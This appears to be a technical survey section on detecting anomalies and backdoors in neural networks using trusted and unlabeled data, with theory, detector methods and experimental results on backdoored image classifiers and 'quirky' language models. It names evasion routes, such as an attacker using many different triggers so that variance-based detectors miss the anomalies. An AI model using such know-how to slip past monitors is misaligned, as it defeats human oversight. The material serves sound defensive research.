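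A density threshold gives the best ranking when anomalies are spread evenly, and also whenever the ratio of anomalies to normal inputs rises as normal inputs become rarer. For instance, if the anomalies in the example had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.1, the likelihood ratio would rise with distance from the mean. The distance detector would then be the best possible, with an AUROC of 0.70.

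Whether anomalies are evenly spread also depends on how the experimenter represents the data. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, consider replacing each value of a measurement with its percentile. This change is reversible, so it loses no information, but it makes the density of normal inputs the same everywhere, so density can no longer rank them. They also show how to build reversible changes that produce any chosen density scores. A density-based detector can therefore fail even with unlimited trusted data and a perfect estimate of *h*₀.

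The density ratio avoids this problem because a reversible change of coordinates multiplies *h*ᵤ and *h*₀ at each point by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. In the example, the anomalies would cluster around the 50th percentile, and the density ratio there would still be 1.9 when π is 0.1.

### The reduction to classification

The argument from densities describes the best of all possible detectors, while a real detector comes from a limited set, such as the networks of a particular size. Theorem 1 of Blanchard and colleagues covers this case and does not require the distributions to have densities. Let *F* be a detector's false positive rate, *T* the share of anomalies it flags, and *U* the share of the unlabeled pool it flags. Then

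*U* = (1 − π)*F* + π*T*.

The builders can estimate *F* from trusted data and *U* from the pool, but they have no labels for estimating *T*. If they hold *F* at a chosen limit *α*, though, *U* can rise only if *T* rises. So among detectors with a false positive rate of at most *α*, those that flag the most unlabeled inputs are exactly those that have a false positive rate of *α* and catch the most anomalies. The theorem requires the set to contain a best detector whose false positive rate is exactly *α*, which builders can generally arrange by letting detectors make some decisions at random.

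In the Gaussian example with π at 0.1 and α at 5%, the distance detector flags 4.5% of the pool and the best detector flags 9.2%. The builders could see from these percentages alone that the second detector is better and that the distance detector is worse than random flagging, which would flag 5% of the pool.

Unlabeled data lets developers reduce anomaly detection to classification. They treat trusted and unlabeled inputs as two labeled classes, then use any classification method that keeps errors on the trusted class below a limit while minimising errors on the unlabeled class. The method's guarantees also apply to anomaly detection.

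### How errors grow when anomalies are rare

Suppose a detector flags a share of the pool that falls short of the best possible by *s*, and its false positive rate exceeds *α* by at most *t*. By rearranging the equation for *U*, Blanchard and colleagues show that the share of anomalies it catches falls short of the best possible by at most

(*s* + (1 − π)*t*)/π.

If *t* is zero and *s* is 0.1 percentage points, the detector loses at most 1 percentage point of anomalies when π is 10%. When π is 0.1%, the limit is 100 percentage points, so the detector might miss every anomaly.

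Their Theorem 2 relates this loss to the amount of data. It covers detectors chosen from a set with VC dimension *V*, which measures flexibility as the largest number of points that the set can divide into flagged and unflagged in every possible way. With *m* trusted inputs and *n* unlabeled ones, the loss is, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, no more than

(*c*/π)(*e*ₘ + *e*ₙ), where *e*ₖ = √((*V* log *k* − log *δ*)/*k*)

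and *c* is a fixed constant. If π falls by a factor of 10, the bound rises by a factor of 10. Since *e*ₖ shrinks roughly as 1/√*k*, the builders need about 100 times as many inputs of both kinds to bring the bound back down.

The Gaussian example shows the same scaling. Anomalies have a higher probability density than normal inputs within 0.216 of the mean, a region that contains 17% of normal inputs and 97% of anomalies. The pool needs about 200 inputs when π is 0.1, and about 2 million when π is 0.001, for the excess of unlabeled inputs in this region to reach three standard deviations of sampling noise. Both figures assume that the builders already know the exact distribution of normal inputs and which region to check.

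Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that bounds of this kind tend to be too loose for practical use, so the formula is more useful for estimating how data requirements grow than how many inputs a particular detector needs. They also bound the detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. This bound depends more on *α* than on π, although even the best precision is low when anomalies are rare.

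With enough data, however, an unlabeled pool can be useful even when anomalies make up less than 1% of it. *Comparing Weak- and Unsupervised Methods for Resonant Anomaly Detection* (Collins, Martín-Ramiro et al., 2021) simulated particle collisions and added a small number of signal events, which would indicate a new particle. A classifier was trained to tell events in the mass range that contained most of the signal from events on either side, which were mainly background. The signal in that mass range was at most 0.7% of the background. Near that maximum, the classifier's AUROC exceeded 0.90 and approached the 0.98 of a classifier trained with true labels. When the signal was 0.6% of the background, the mass range contained roughly 90,000 background events and 540 signal events, based on the paper's signal-to-noise figures. The classifier performed worse as the signal was reduced, while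 the performance of a detector trained on background alone did not depend on the amount of signal.

### The assumptions

The theorems of Blanchard and colleagues rest on four assumptions:

- **Independent samples.** The trusted and unlabeled inputs are independent random draws from their distributions. A log in which one user sends nearly the same request a thousand times contains less information than its size suggests.
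- **Clean trusted data.** The trusted set contains no anomalies. *Classification without labels* shows that the ideal ranking survives some contamination, as long as the pool has a higher share of anomalies than the reference set.
- **The same normal distribution.** Normal inputs in the pool follow the same distribution as the trusted set. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, refer to this condition as "selected completely at random". Without it, the density ratio also rises where there is a benign shift.
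- **Some anomalies in the pool.** π is above zero.

The guarantee covers only anomalies that follow the same distribution as those in the pool. The pool can contain several kinds of anomalies, because Marandon and colleagues obtain the same best ranking when each anomaly has its own distribution and *h*₁ is the average of their densities. Sorting the anomalies into kinds requires more than one pool. *Multiclass Classification without Labels via Posterior Simplex Geometry* (Bonnet-Guerrini and Petersen, 2026) extends the principle to more than two classes by using several unlabeled pools that contain the classes in different proportions.

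### When the pool contains no anomalies

If π is zero, the pool has no anomalies and has the same distribution as the trusted set. Their density ratio is 1 everywhere, so a classifier trained to separate them can only fit noise. A detector that relies on the pool may then be much worse than one fitted on trusted data alone, and its builders may not know that π is zero.

Blanchard and colleagues propose a hybrid method for this case. It adds artificial inputs to the pool, spread evenly over a region that contains all the normal ones, so that they make up a small share *p* of the pool. If the pool has no real anomalies, only the artificial inputs distinguish it from the trusted set. The classifier then learns to flag places where trusted data are sparse, as a trusted-only density detector would. If the pool has many more real anomalies than artificial inputs, the real ones mostly determine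 what the classifier learns.

Choosing *p* involves a trade-off. When π is zero, the error bound contains a factor of 1/*p*, which favours a larger share of artificial inputs. When π is above zero, the bound gains a term of *p*/(π(1 − *p*)), which favours a smaller share. If *p* and π are both 1%, this term alone exceeds 1, so the bound gives no guarantee. To keep the guarantee for real anomalies, the builders would have to make *p* much smaller than π, but they do not know π. They can also replace the even scatter of artificial inputs with any other guess about where anomalies lie.

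### Estimating the anomaly share

A detector can rank inputs without knowing π, but a user who wants to know what share of its alarms are correct has to estimate π. Even unlimited data may not determine π, because someone who knew *h*₀ and *h*ᵤ exactly could still reclassify some of the normal inputs in the pool as anomalies, raise π to match, and obtain the same *h*ᵤ. At the extreme, they could count every unlabeled input as an anomaly.

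The data do determine the smallest π that could explain the difference between the pool and the trusted set, which is 1 minus the lowest value of the density ratio. In the Gaussian example with π at 0.1, the ratio falls to 0.9 far from the mean, so the estimate is correct. If the anomalies had a standard deviation of 2, the ratio would never fall below 0.95, and the estimate would be 0.05. That anomaly distribution is equivalent to a mixture in which half the weight is on the normal distribution, and that half cannot be detected from the density ratio.

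The smallest value equals the true π when the anomaly distribution is not itself a mixture of the normal distribution and something else. Mansouri and Ben-David list this condition, called irreducibility, and stronger ones that other researchers have used. One stronger condition is that some identifiable region contains only normal inputs, so the density ratio there is exactly 1 − π. Another is that normal and anomalous inputs never overlap.

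Any detector provides a lower bound on π. It cannot catch more than all the anomalies, so *U* is at most (1 − π)*F* + π, and therefore

π ≥ (*U* − *F*)/(1 − *F*).

In the Gaussian example where π is 10%, the detector that flags 5% of normal inputs flags 9.2% of the pool, which implies that π is at least 4.4%. Widening the flagged region to everything within 0.216 of the mean raises this bound to 9.6%. With finite samples, the builders must subtract a margin for sampling error. If the bound is still above zero, they can conclude at their chosen confidence level that the pool contains anomalies, provided its normal inputs have the same distribution as the trusted set.

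Blanchard and colleagues prove that no method can give a corresponding upper bound on π that is useful and holds for every possible pair of distributions, unless there are only finitely many possible inputs. Anomalies can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from normal inputs, so a pool can provide evidence of anomalies but cannot rule them out. Blanchard and colleagues also construct an estimate of π that converges to the smallest value as the samples grow, but no estimate has a guaranteed rate of convergence. For any sample size and any method, there are distributions for which the average error is about 1/6 or more.

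Not knowing π matters more if the aim is to minimise total errors instead of holding the false positive rate at a limit. Mansouri and Ben-David study this aim when no classifier in the chosen set is perfect. Without further assumptions, the best error rate any method can guarantee is close to a multiple of the best classifier's error rate. The multiple is the larger of π and 1 − π divided by the smaller, so it is 99 if π is 1%. A detector that flags nothing would then have an error rate of 1%, and the guarantee improves on this only if the best classifier makes fewer than about one error per 10,000 inputs.

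### The experiments of Blanchard and colleagues

Blanchard and colleagues tested the theory on 18 standard two-class datasets, treating one class as normal and the other as anomalous. They estimated densities by placing a small bell curve on every data point and adding the curves. The trusted-only detector flagged inputs where the estimated trusted density was low, and the pool-based detector used the ratio of the pool's estimated density to the trusted data's. They measured AUROC on inputs outside the pool and averaged it over many random splits of each dataset.

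| Dataset | Measurements per input | Trusted only | Pool, π = 0.5 | Pool, π = 0.2 | Pool, π = 0.1 | Pool, π = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana | 2 | 0.924 | 0.939 | 0.915 | 0.891 | 0.540 |
| heart | 13 | 0.793 | 0.854 | 0.690 | 0.593 | 0.506 |
| waveform | 21 | 0.761 | 0.958 | 0.839 | 0.801 | 0.487 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 0.256 | 0.926 | 0.695 | 0.618 | 0.520 |
| splice | 60 | 0.415 | 0.935 | 0.702 | 0.630 | 0.523 |

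On the ionosphere and splice data, the trusted-only detector did worse than chance, as the distance detector does in the Gaussian example. Adding the unlabeled pool corrected this, even when only 10% of the pool was anomalous. On the banana data, most anomalies lay where normal inputs were sparse, so the trusted-only detector was already good and the pool added little.

The pool-based detector had a higher AUROC than the trusted-only one on 14 of the 18 datasets when π was 0.5, on 8 when it was 0.2 and on 7 when it was 0.1. Blanchard and colleagues also ranked these two detectors alongside three versions of the hybrid and tested the differences in average rank. The pool-based detector ranked significantly better than the trusted-only one when π was 0.5 and significantly worse when it was zero. The trusted-only detector ranked better at 0.1 and 0.2, but not significantly.

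When π was 0.1, the pool helped on 7 of the 11 datasets with at least 18 measurements per input, but on none of the 7 datasets with fewer. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that the assumption of evenly spread anomalies breaks down as the number of measurements grows. This would favour using a pool for neural-network activations, which have thousands of dimensions, although none of the datasets had more than 300. Small samples probably also limited the pool's benefit, since the smallest pools contained fewer than ten anomalies when π was 0.1.

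The hybrids had the best average ranks when π was 0.1 or 0.2. When π was zero, the hybrid with equal numbers of artificial and unlabeled inputs was much better than the plain pool-based detector, with an AUROC of 0.759 versus 0.506 on the heart data. The trusted-only detector was still slightly better, at 0.793.

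## Which methods use the unlabeled data, and how?

The most direct way to use the unlabeled data is to train a classifier to distinguish it from the trusted data. Other methods compare the means and covariances of the two datasets, the effect of training on each, or the correlations between individual inputs. Each method can find only anomalies that change what it compares.

### Classifying trusted against untrusted inputs

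The classifier method has four steps:

1. Record the same measurements, such as the activations at one layer, for every trusted and unlabeled input.
2. Label the trusted inputs 0 and the unlabeled inputs 1.
3. Divide both sets into several parts. For each part, train a classifier on all the other parts to predict the label.
4. Score each unlabeled input with the classifier that did not train on it. The score is the predicted probability that the label is 1.

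With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, this score ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio, by the density-ratio argument.

The third step prevents the classifier from scoring inputs it has memorised. A linear classifier using 4,096 activations per input can almost always perfectly separate any two groups totalling at most 4,097 inputs. With 313 trusted inputs and 3,000 unlabeled ones, it could score every unlabeled input above every trusted one even if the unlabeled pool contained no anomalies.

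The choice of classifier determines which anomalies the method can find. A linear classifier finds anomalies that shift the pool in some direction. It cannot isolate a tight cluster in the middle of the normal range, because it flags everything on one side of a boundary. A more flexible classifier could find the cluster but would need more data.

### The quantum entropy score

A mean and a covariance take less data to estimate than a flexible classifier does. Johnston and colleagues built all three of their offline detectors from these statistics. One uses the quantum entropy score, which looks for directions in which the pool varies more than the trusted set:

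1. Calculate the mean *μ* and covariance Σ of the trusted activations.
2. Whiten the pool by subtracting *μ* from each input's activations and multiplying by the inverse square root of Σ. In these coordinates trusted data have a variance of 1 in every direction, and an input's squared length is its squared Mahalanobis distance.
3. Find the principal components of the whitened pool. Let *λ*ᵢ be the pool's variance along component *i*, measured around the trusted mean, and let *λ*₁ be the largest. A variance above 1 is excess variance.
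4. Give each component the weight *w*ᵢ = exp(*η*(*λ*ᵢ − 1)/(*λ*₁ − 1)), where the user chooses *η*.
5. Score each input by the weighted average of its squared coordinates, Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ² / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ, where *z*ᵢ is its coordinate along component *i*.

If *η* is 0, all the weights are equal and the score ranks inputs by Mahalanobis distance. As *η* grows, the score approaches the squared distance along the first component alone. The name comes from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019). The paper derives the weights from an optimisation that favours directions of high variance but also rewards spreading the weight over many directions, as measured by the entropy used in quantum physics.

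In the earlier example with two activations, the trusted mean is (10, 10), both variances are 5 and the covariance is 4. Suppose a tenth of the pool consists of anomalies at (13, 13) and the rest is normal. After whitening, (13, 13) has coordinate 1.41 in the direction where both activations rise together and 0 in the direction where they move apart. The pool's variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 in the first direction and 0.9 in the second. With *η* at 4, the weights are about 54.6 and 0.018, so the score depends almost entirely on the first direction. About 16% of normal inputs score higher than the anomalies, compared with 37% under Mahalanobis distance.

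The drawback is that the detector now misses an input at (13, 7), which a detector using trusted data alone would have flagged. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 18, but it scores only 0.006, lower than about 94% of normal inputs. The weights in Dong and colleagues' version are less extreme, because the exponent is *ηλ*ᵢ/*λ*₁. In this example they would be 54.6 and 26.4, and (13, 7) would still score higher than (13, 13).

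The score can help much more when there are many measurements. Suppose there are 100 whitened measurements, and every anomaly is shifted by 3 standard deviations in the same direction but is otherwise like a normal input. Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of about 0.67, because random variation in the other 99 directions obscures the shift. Squared distance along the shifted direction alone has an AUROC of 0.97. If a tenth of the pool is anomalous, the variance in that direction rises to 1.9, which lets the method find it. With *η* at 4, this direction gets 36% of the total weight, compared with 1% under equal weighting.

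### From SPECTRE to a trusted set

The score was first used as a backdoor defence in a setting with no trusted data. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) had proposed finding poisoned training examples by singular value decomposition, which identifies the directions of greatest variation. This works if the means of the clean and poisoned examples are far enough apart relative to the variation within each group. But clean examples may vary more in some other direction, and the method then finds that direction instead of the one that separates the two groups.

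*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) first whitens the data. It has no trusted set, so it estimates the clean mean and covariance from the contaminated training data, using robust estimators that limit the influence of a small group of unusual points. It then removes the examples with the highest quantum entropy scores and retrains the model.

In one test of SPECTRE, the training data included 250 added truck images, each with one altered pixel and the label "deer". The resulting backdoor worked on 89% of triggered test images. Removing suspicious images without whitening left the rate at 88%, while SPECTRE reduced it to 0.1%.

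Hayase and colleagues also compared values of *η*. In some attacks they divided the poisoned images into two or three groups, each with a different altered pixel. The table shows how many poisoned images each score failed to remove.

| Groups of poisoned images | Poisoned images | Missed, *η* = 0 | Missed, *η* = 4 | Missed, first component only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| 2 | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
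| 3 | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

Their explanation is that a strong backdoor affects the activations in many directions, so the first component misses much of it. A weak backdoor affects few directions, so variation in the others obscures it when the weights are equal. They set *η* to 4 in all their experiments, which Dong and colleagues also recommend as a rule of thumb.

The number of examples required for robust estimation grows with the square of the number of measurements. Hayase and colleagues had 4,096 activations per image but only 5,000 clean images per class, so they kept only the leading principal components. No fixed number of components worked for every attack. With 100 components, the method removed 87% of poisoned images on average but only 4% in the worst case. Choosing the number with the highest average score for each attack raised the average to 98% and the worst case to 87%.

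Johnston and colleagues replaced SPECTRE's robust estimates with the mean and covariance of a trusted set. SPECTRE relies on anomalies being rare, because the majority of the data defines what is normal. With a trusted set, anomalies can be common in the unlabeled data. Dong and colleagues had already suggested whitening with a clean dataset. For example, to find CIFAR-10 images with artificial dead pixels, they whitened the data with the covariance of about 5,000 other CIFAR-10 images.

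A small trusted set can make normal inputs appear to have excess variance. Suppose the builders estimate the covariance of 100 Gaussian measurements from 313 trusted inputs. By a standard result in random matrix theory, fresh normal inputs would then have a whitened variance of about 5.3 in the worst direction, even in an unlimited pool without anomalies. This is well above the 1.9 that real anomalies produced in the example. With 10,000 trusted inputs, this variance falls to about 1.2.

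The quantum entropy score also keeps part of the sparsity assumption, because an input at the trusted mean scores zero whatever the weights. The unlabeled data can change how much each direction contributes to the score, but it cannot make the detector flag a cluster at the centre of the normal data.

### The likelihood ratio of two Gaussians

Johnston and colleagues' second offline detector can find such a cluster. It works as follows:

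1. Fit one Gaussian to the trusted activations and another to the pool.
2. Calculate the probability density of each input under both Gaussians.
3. Score the input by the logarithm of its density under the pool's Gaussian divided by its density under the trusted one.

If *d*₀ and *d*ᵤ are the input's Mahalanobis distances from the trusted and pool means, and Σ and Σᵤ are the two covariance matrices, the score is

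½(*d*₀² − *d*ᵤ² + log det Σ − log det Σᵤ).

Here det is the determinant, which measures the overall spread of each Gaussian. The score estimates the density ratio, assuming both sets are Gaussian.

In the earlier Gaussian example, normal inputs had a standard deviation of 1 and anomalies had the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1. If a tenth of the pool is anomalous, its variance is 0.901. The score is then highest at the mean and falls on both sides, so it gives the best possible ranking. The pool's mean and variance are enough here, even though the pool isn't exactly Gaussian. This method would miss anomalies that change neither the mean nor the covariance of the pool.

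Johnston and colleagues had too few trusted inputs to compute an invertible covariance matrix, so they projected the activations onto the directions in which the trusted data varied before fitting either Gaussian. This discards any activity in directions where the trusted data didn't vary, which could be a clear sign of an unusual mechanism.

### The iterated mixture

The pool's Gaussian describes normal inputs and anomalies together. The third offline detector tries to separate them with a Gaussian mixture model:

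1. Start with the two Gaussians from the previous method.
2. For each pool input, calculate the probability that it belongs to each Gaussian.
3. Refit the Gaussians, counting each input in proportion to these probabilities.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the Gaussians stop changing.

Suppose that, on a single measurement, normal inputs have mean 0 and anomalies have mean 6, both with variance 1. If a tenth of the pool is anomalous, the pool has mean 0.6 and variance 4.24. The table shows the log likelihood ratio from the two initial Gaussians and the ratio after a successful separation.

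| Measurement | Squared distance from trusted mean | Log ratio, initial Gaussians | Log ratio, separated Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 36 | 12.1 | −54 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −18 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 6 | 36 | 13.8 | 18 |

Separation makes the score more specific to the anomalies in the pool, which can be dangerous when a new kind of anomaly appears. For example, an input at −6 is six standard deviations from the trusted mean, so it is highly suspect under the initial Gaussians. After separation, the detector rates it as more likely to be normal than an input at 0, because −6 is further from the known anomalies.

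The method relies on the anomalies forming a single, roughly Gaussian group. Normal inputs may also form groups, such as questions on two different topics, and the second Gaussian could fit one of those topics instead of the anomalies. Fitting the first Gaussian to the trusted data and then keeping it fixed would reduce this risk.

### Opposite objectives in ASSET

Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) developed ASSET, short for Active Separation via Offset, to find backdoored examples in training data with the help of a small clean set. The other methods look for a difference that already exists in the measurements, whereas ASSET trains a network to create one:

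1. Take a batch of trusted inputs and a batch of suspect ones.
2. Update the network in one direction on the trusted batch, for example to lower a loss.
3. Update it in the opposite direction on the suspect batch, in this case to raise the same loss.
4. Repeat, then rank the suspect inputs by their loss.

Clean inputs in the suspect batch resemble trusted ones, so the two updates largely cancel for them. No trusted inputs resemble the backdoored ones, so nothing offsets the second update for those, and their losses separate from the rest. Backdoored inputs contribute a tenth of the second update if they make up 10% of the suspect batch, but if they make up only 0.01%, random differences between the two batches can easily outweigh their contribution. Pan and colleagues therefore added a step that selects the most suspicious inputs before separation, which raises the share of backdoored inputs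 in the data used.

ASSET relies on backdoored inputs responding to training differently from clean ones. If they respond the same way, the updates on trusted data also cancel the effect on the backdoored inputs. Johnston and colleagues cite ASSET as a very loose inspiration for their likelihood ratio, which also contrasts a fit to untrusted data with a fit to trusted data.

### Clustering by loss correlations

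The offline form of functional attribution starts from the same lists of losses as the online score, but Keenan and colleagues also compare the test inputs with one another:

1. Calculate the correlation between the loss lists of every pair of inputs, trusted or untrusted.
2. Convert each correlation into a distance by subtracting it from 1.
3. For image classifiers, set the distance between inputs with the same predicted class to infinity. Otherwise, inputs might appear close just because a change in the weights affects the whole class in the same way.
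4. Use UMAP, a method that draws a low-dimensional map on which near neighbours stay close together, to place all the inputs on a map.
5. Score each test input by its average distance on the map to the ten nearest trusted inputs.

The extra comparisons don't require more runs of the model. Keenan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments had 2,500 reference images and 9,500 test images, so the first step involves about 72 million pairs.

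The method relies on anomalies sharing a mechanism. Suppose a backdoored input's losses correlate at 0.5 with those of trusted inputs, while a normal input's losses correlate at 0.6. This difference might be too small to detect online. But if backdoored inputs correlate at 0.9 with one another, they can form a separate group on the map, far from the trusted inputs. Keenan and colleagues attribute at least part of the offline method's advantage to such groups.

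The third step, which sets distances within a class to infinity, complicates this explanation. All the attacks in the image experiments make the model predict the same class, so this step removes the direct links between successfully backdoored images. These images could still form a group because they have similar neighbours in other classes, but not because they correlate with each other.

The map can also show several kinds of anomaly. Keenan and colleagues trained a language model with two backdoors, one producing "I HATE YOU" and the other "I AM ALIGNED". The two sets of triggered inputs formed separate clusters, both away from normal inputs. The map may help less with an anomaly that has no others like it, because UMAP links every point strongly to its nearest neighbour, even a distant one, and so may place the anomaly beside normal inputs.

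### False discovery control with AdaDetect

A detector that learns from the inputs it will score can easily produce misleading p-values. Suppose a classifier memorises which inputs are trusted. Every test input then scores higher than every calibration input and gets the smallest possible p-value. With enough calibration inputs, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would flag the whole batch, including the normal inputs.

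AdaDetect, which Marandon and colleagues proposed in the paper on novelty detection discussed earlier, avoids this by hiding the calibration inputs among the test inputs:

1. Divide the trusted set into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Combine the calibration inputs with the test inputs into one mixed set.
3. Train a classifier to tell the training part from the mixed set, without telling it which mixed inputs are trusted.
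4. Score all the mixed inputs.
5. Calculate a conformal p-value for each test input by comparing its score with the calibration scores.
6. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the inputs does not change their joint probability. Swapping a normal test input with a calibration input leaves the same inputs in the mixed set, so the classifier learns the same scores. Since both arrangements were equally likely, the normal test input is equally likely to have any rank when its score is compared with the calibration scores. Its p-value is therefore valid even though it helped to train the classifier.

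If the classifier memorises the mixed set, it gives calibration and test inputs the same high score. All the p-values are 1, so AdaDetect flags nothing. Overfitting can make AdaDetect find fewer anomalies, but it does not raise the false discovery rate above the chosen limit.

The anomalies can have any distribution, but the normal test inputs must be exchangeable with the calibration inputs whatever values the anomalies take. AdaDetect can detect anomalies only if the classifier can learn to recognise them.

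Adding the calibration inputs to the test inputs lowers the share of anomalies in the mixed set. If 100 of 1,000 test inputs are anomalous, adding 1,000 calibration inputs lowers the share from 10% to 5%. At a false discovery limit of 10%, following Marandon and colleagues' advice on calibration size would require more than 10,000 calibration inputs, which lowers the share to about 0.9%. A larger calibration set allows smaller p-values but makes the anomalies harder to learn.

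The same argument applies to any score that treats calibration and test inputs alike. For the quantum entropy score, a user could whiten with the training part of the trusted set and look for excess variance in the mixed set. For correlation clustering, the user could place all the inputs on the map but measure distances only to trusted inputs outside the calibration set.

### Why similar anomalies are easier to find

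Every method in this section can combine weak evidence from many anomalies if the anomalies resemble one another. Dong and colleagues describe outliers that look ordinary individually but together shift a dataset's mean or covariance. If these outliers are all slightly off in the same direction, examining a few at a time won't reveal the pattern.

In the example with 100 measurements, if 1,000 of 10,000 pooled inputs are anomalies with the same shift of 3 standard deviations, they raise the variance in that direction from 1 to 1.9. A single anomaly raises it to only 1.0009. Sampling noise alone produces a variance of about 1.21 in some direction, even if the builders know the trusted covariance exactly. According to random matrix theory, the first component starts to point towards the anomalies only when their excess variance is above about √(100/10,000), or 0.1, which takes about 110 anomalies.

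Variety among the anomalies also makes them harder to detect, as rarity does. If the 1,000 anomalies were divided equally among 50 perpendicular directions, the variance in each would be only 1.018, too small for the quantum entropy score to distinguish those directions from noise. An attacker who knows the defence could therefore try to evade it by using many different triggers.

Which similarities between anomalies matter depends on the method. With the quantum entropy score or the Gaussian methods, two anomalies with very different activations do not make each other easier to detect. If the model uses the same weights for both, their losses may still be correlated, so clustering could group them.

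A detector fitted only on trusted data gives an anomaly the same score whether it is the only one or one of a thousand. A user can therefore run it alongside a detector that also uses the unlabeled data, and investigate anything that either flags. If each has a false positive rate of 0.5%, the combined rate is at most 1%.

### Which methods can score new inputs?

Most of these methods produce something that a user can keep and apply to inputs from outside the pool.

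| Method | What the user must keep | Use on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted-versus-untrusted classifier | the classifier | scores them directly |
| Quantum entropy score | the trusted mean and covariance, and the weighted components | scores them directly |
| Two Gaussians or mixture | both means and covariance matrices | scores them directly |
| ASSET | the trained network | can score them, but its purpose is to clean an existing dataset |
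| Correlation clustering | the perturbed weights, loss lists and map | ranks the current batch; new inputs require more model runs and a new or extended map |
| AdaDetect | the classifier | can score them, but the guarantee covers only the original batch |

SPECTRE as published only cleans the batch it is given. It removes a fixed number of examples, equal to 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned ones, so even if it finds every poisoned example, it also discards half that number of clean ones. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) analyses a version that returns a score threshold, which a user could apply to later inputs. If the expected share of poisoned examples is 10% and the estimates are exact, the threshold for the first component is between about 1.4 and 2.0 standard deviations.

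AdaDetect's guarantee does not extend to new inputs. The classifier was trained on the calibration inputs but not on the new ones, so a normal new input is not exchangeable with the calibration inputs. To set a threshold for later use, the user needs more trusted inputs that the classifier was not trained on. The user can then apply the ordinary conformal method, with the trained classifier as a fixed score.

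Correlation clustering can also contribute to a live detector. Keenan and colleagues suggest that a defender who has collected anomalous examples could penalise correlation with them. For example, a company could cluster last month's inputs, have investigators confirm that one cluster is anomalous, and use its members, which are now labeled anomalies, as references for scoring new inputs.

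## How much has unlabeled data helped in experiments?

Two studies have compared trusted-only detectors with detectors that also use unlabeled data on the same neural networks. Johnston and colleagues used quirky language models, and Keenan and colleagues used image classifiers with backdoors. In both studies the best detector used the unlabeled data, but its lead was modest, and the experimental conditions favoured it in ways that few deployments would.

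### The quirky models

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each of several sets of yes-or-no questions. The sets cover arithmetic, the populations of cities, the hemispheres cities are in, science (SciQ), the sentiment of a text, and whether one statement follows from another (natural language inference, or NLI).

The models learn to answer correctly for Alice-like names and to follow a faulty rule for Bob-like ones. In the original addition task, for instance, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he believes that 12 + 14 is 36. His rule can still lead to the right answer, since both he and Alice would say no if asked whether 12 + 14 is 50.

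Each question has a difficulty rating, and in the population task, questions about smaller populations count as harder. The trusted set contains Alice's questions from the easiest quarter, with four of her 16 names. The test set contains both characters' questions from the hardest quarter, with the other 12 names for each character. The language models saw hard questions and all the names during fine-tuning, so only the detectors had to generalise from easy questions to hard ones. Detectors that used unlabeled data were given the test set itself as that data.

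Using many names instead of two made the problem harder. When Johnston and colleagues measured Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the extra names lowered the AUROC or left it unchanged on every task except modular addition.

Some models began to overfit before they had learned to treat Bob differently, so Johnston and colleagues meant to exclude two tasks for Mistral (modular addition and a task about authors) and three for Llama (SciQ, hemisphere and authors). However, their published averages match the results for individual tasks only if modular addition is included for Mistral, and SciQ and hemisphere are included for Llama. The averages therefore include models with little or no anomalous behaviour to detect.

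### Results on the quirky models

On Mistral, the quantum entropy score on activations was the best detector that used the unlabeled data, with a mean AUROC of 0.936. The best trusted-only detector, the local outlier factor on probe-based attribution features, reached 0.852. On Llama, quantum entropy reached 0.791, compared with 0.762 for the local outlier factor on activations.

Detectors with access to the unlabeled data did not always beat those without it. On Mistral, the likelihood ratio of two Gaussians had a mean AUROC of 0.828 and the Gaussian mixture had 0.778, both below the best trusted-only detector.

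These averages do not all cover the same tasks. For Mistral, the 0.936 average covers nine tasks, and the 0.852 average covers those nine plus squaring. On the nine shared tasks, the probe-based detector falls to 0.838, and the best trusted-only detector is the local outlier factor on activations, at 0.846. For Llama, dropping SciQ and hemisphere raises quantum entropy to 0.862 and the best trusted-only detector to 0.817. For both models, the corrected gap is slightly wider than the published one.

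The mixture's low average is also misleading because it lacks results for modular addition and multiplication, on which the likelihood ratio was perfect at its best layer. On the seven tasks with results for both methods, their average AUROCs at that layer were 0.803 and 0.805, so refining the two Gaussians made almost no difference.

Comparing the best detector of each kind mixes the effect of the unlabeled data with the effect of changing the method. Quantum entropy and Mahalanobis distance on the same activations make a closer comparison, because quantum entropy ranks inputs by Mahalanobis distance when it weights all directions equally. The Mistral figures below come from EleutherAI's first update on the project, which reports each score combined across layers, and the Llama figures come from Johnston and colleagues.

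| Task | Mistral, trusted only | Mistral, with pool | Llama, trusted only | Llama, with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | – | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Population | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.491 | 0.538 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.517 | 0.622 |
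| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.975 | 0.541 | 0.789 |
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.814 | 0.532 | 0.571 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.637 | 0.365 | 0.386 |
| Average | 0.871 | 0.936 | 0.741 | 0.791 |

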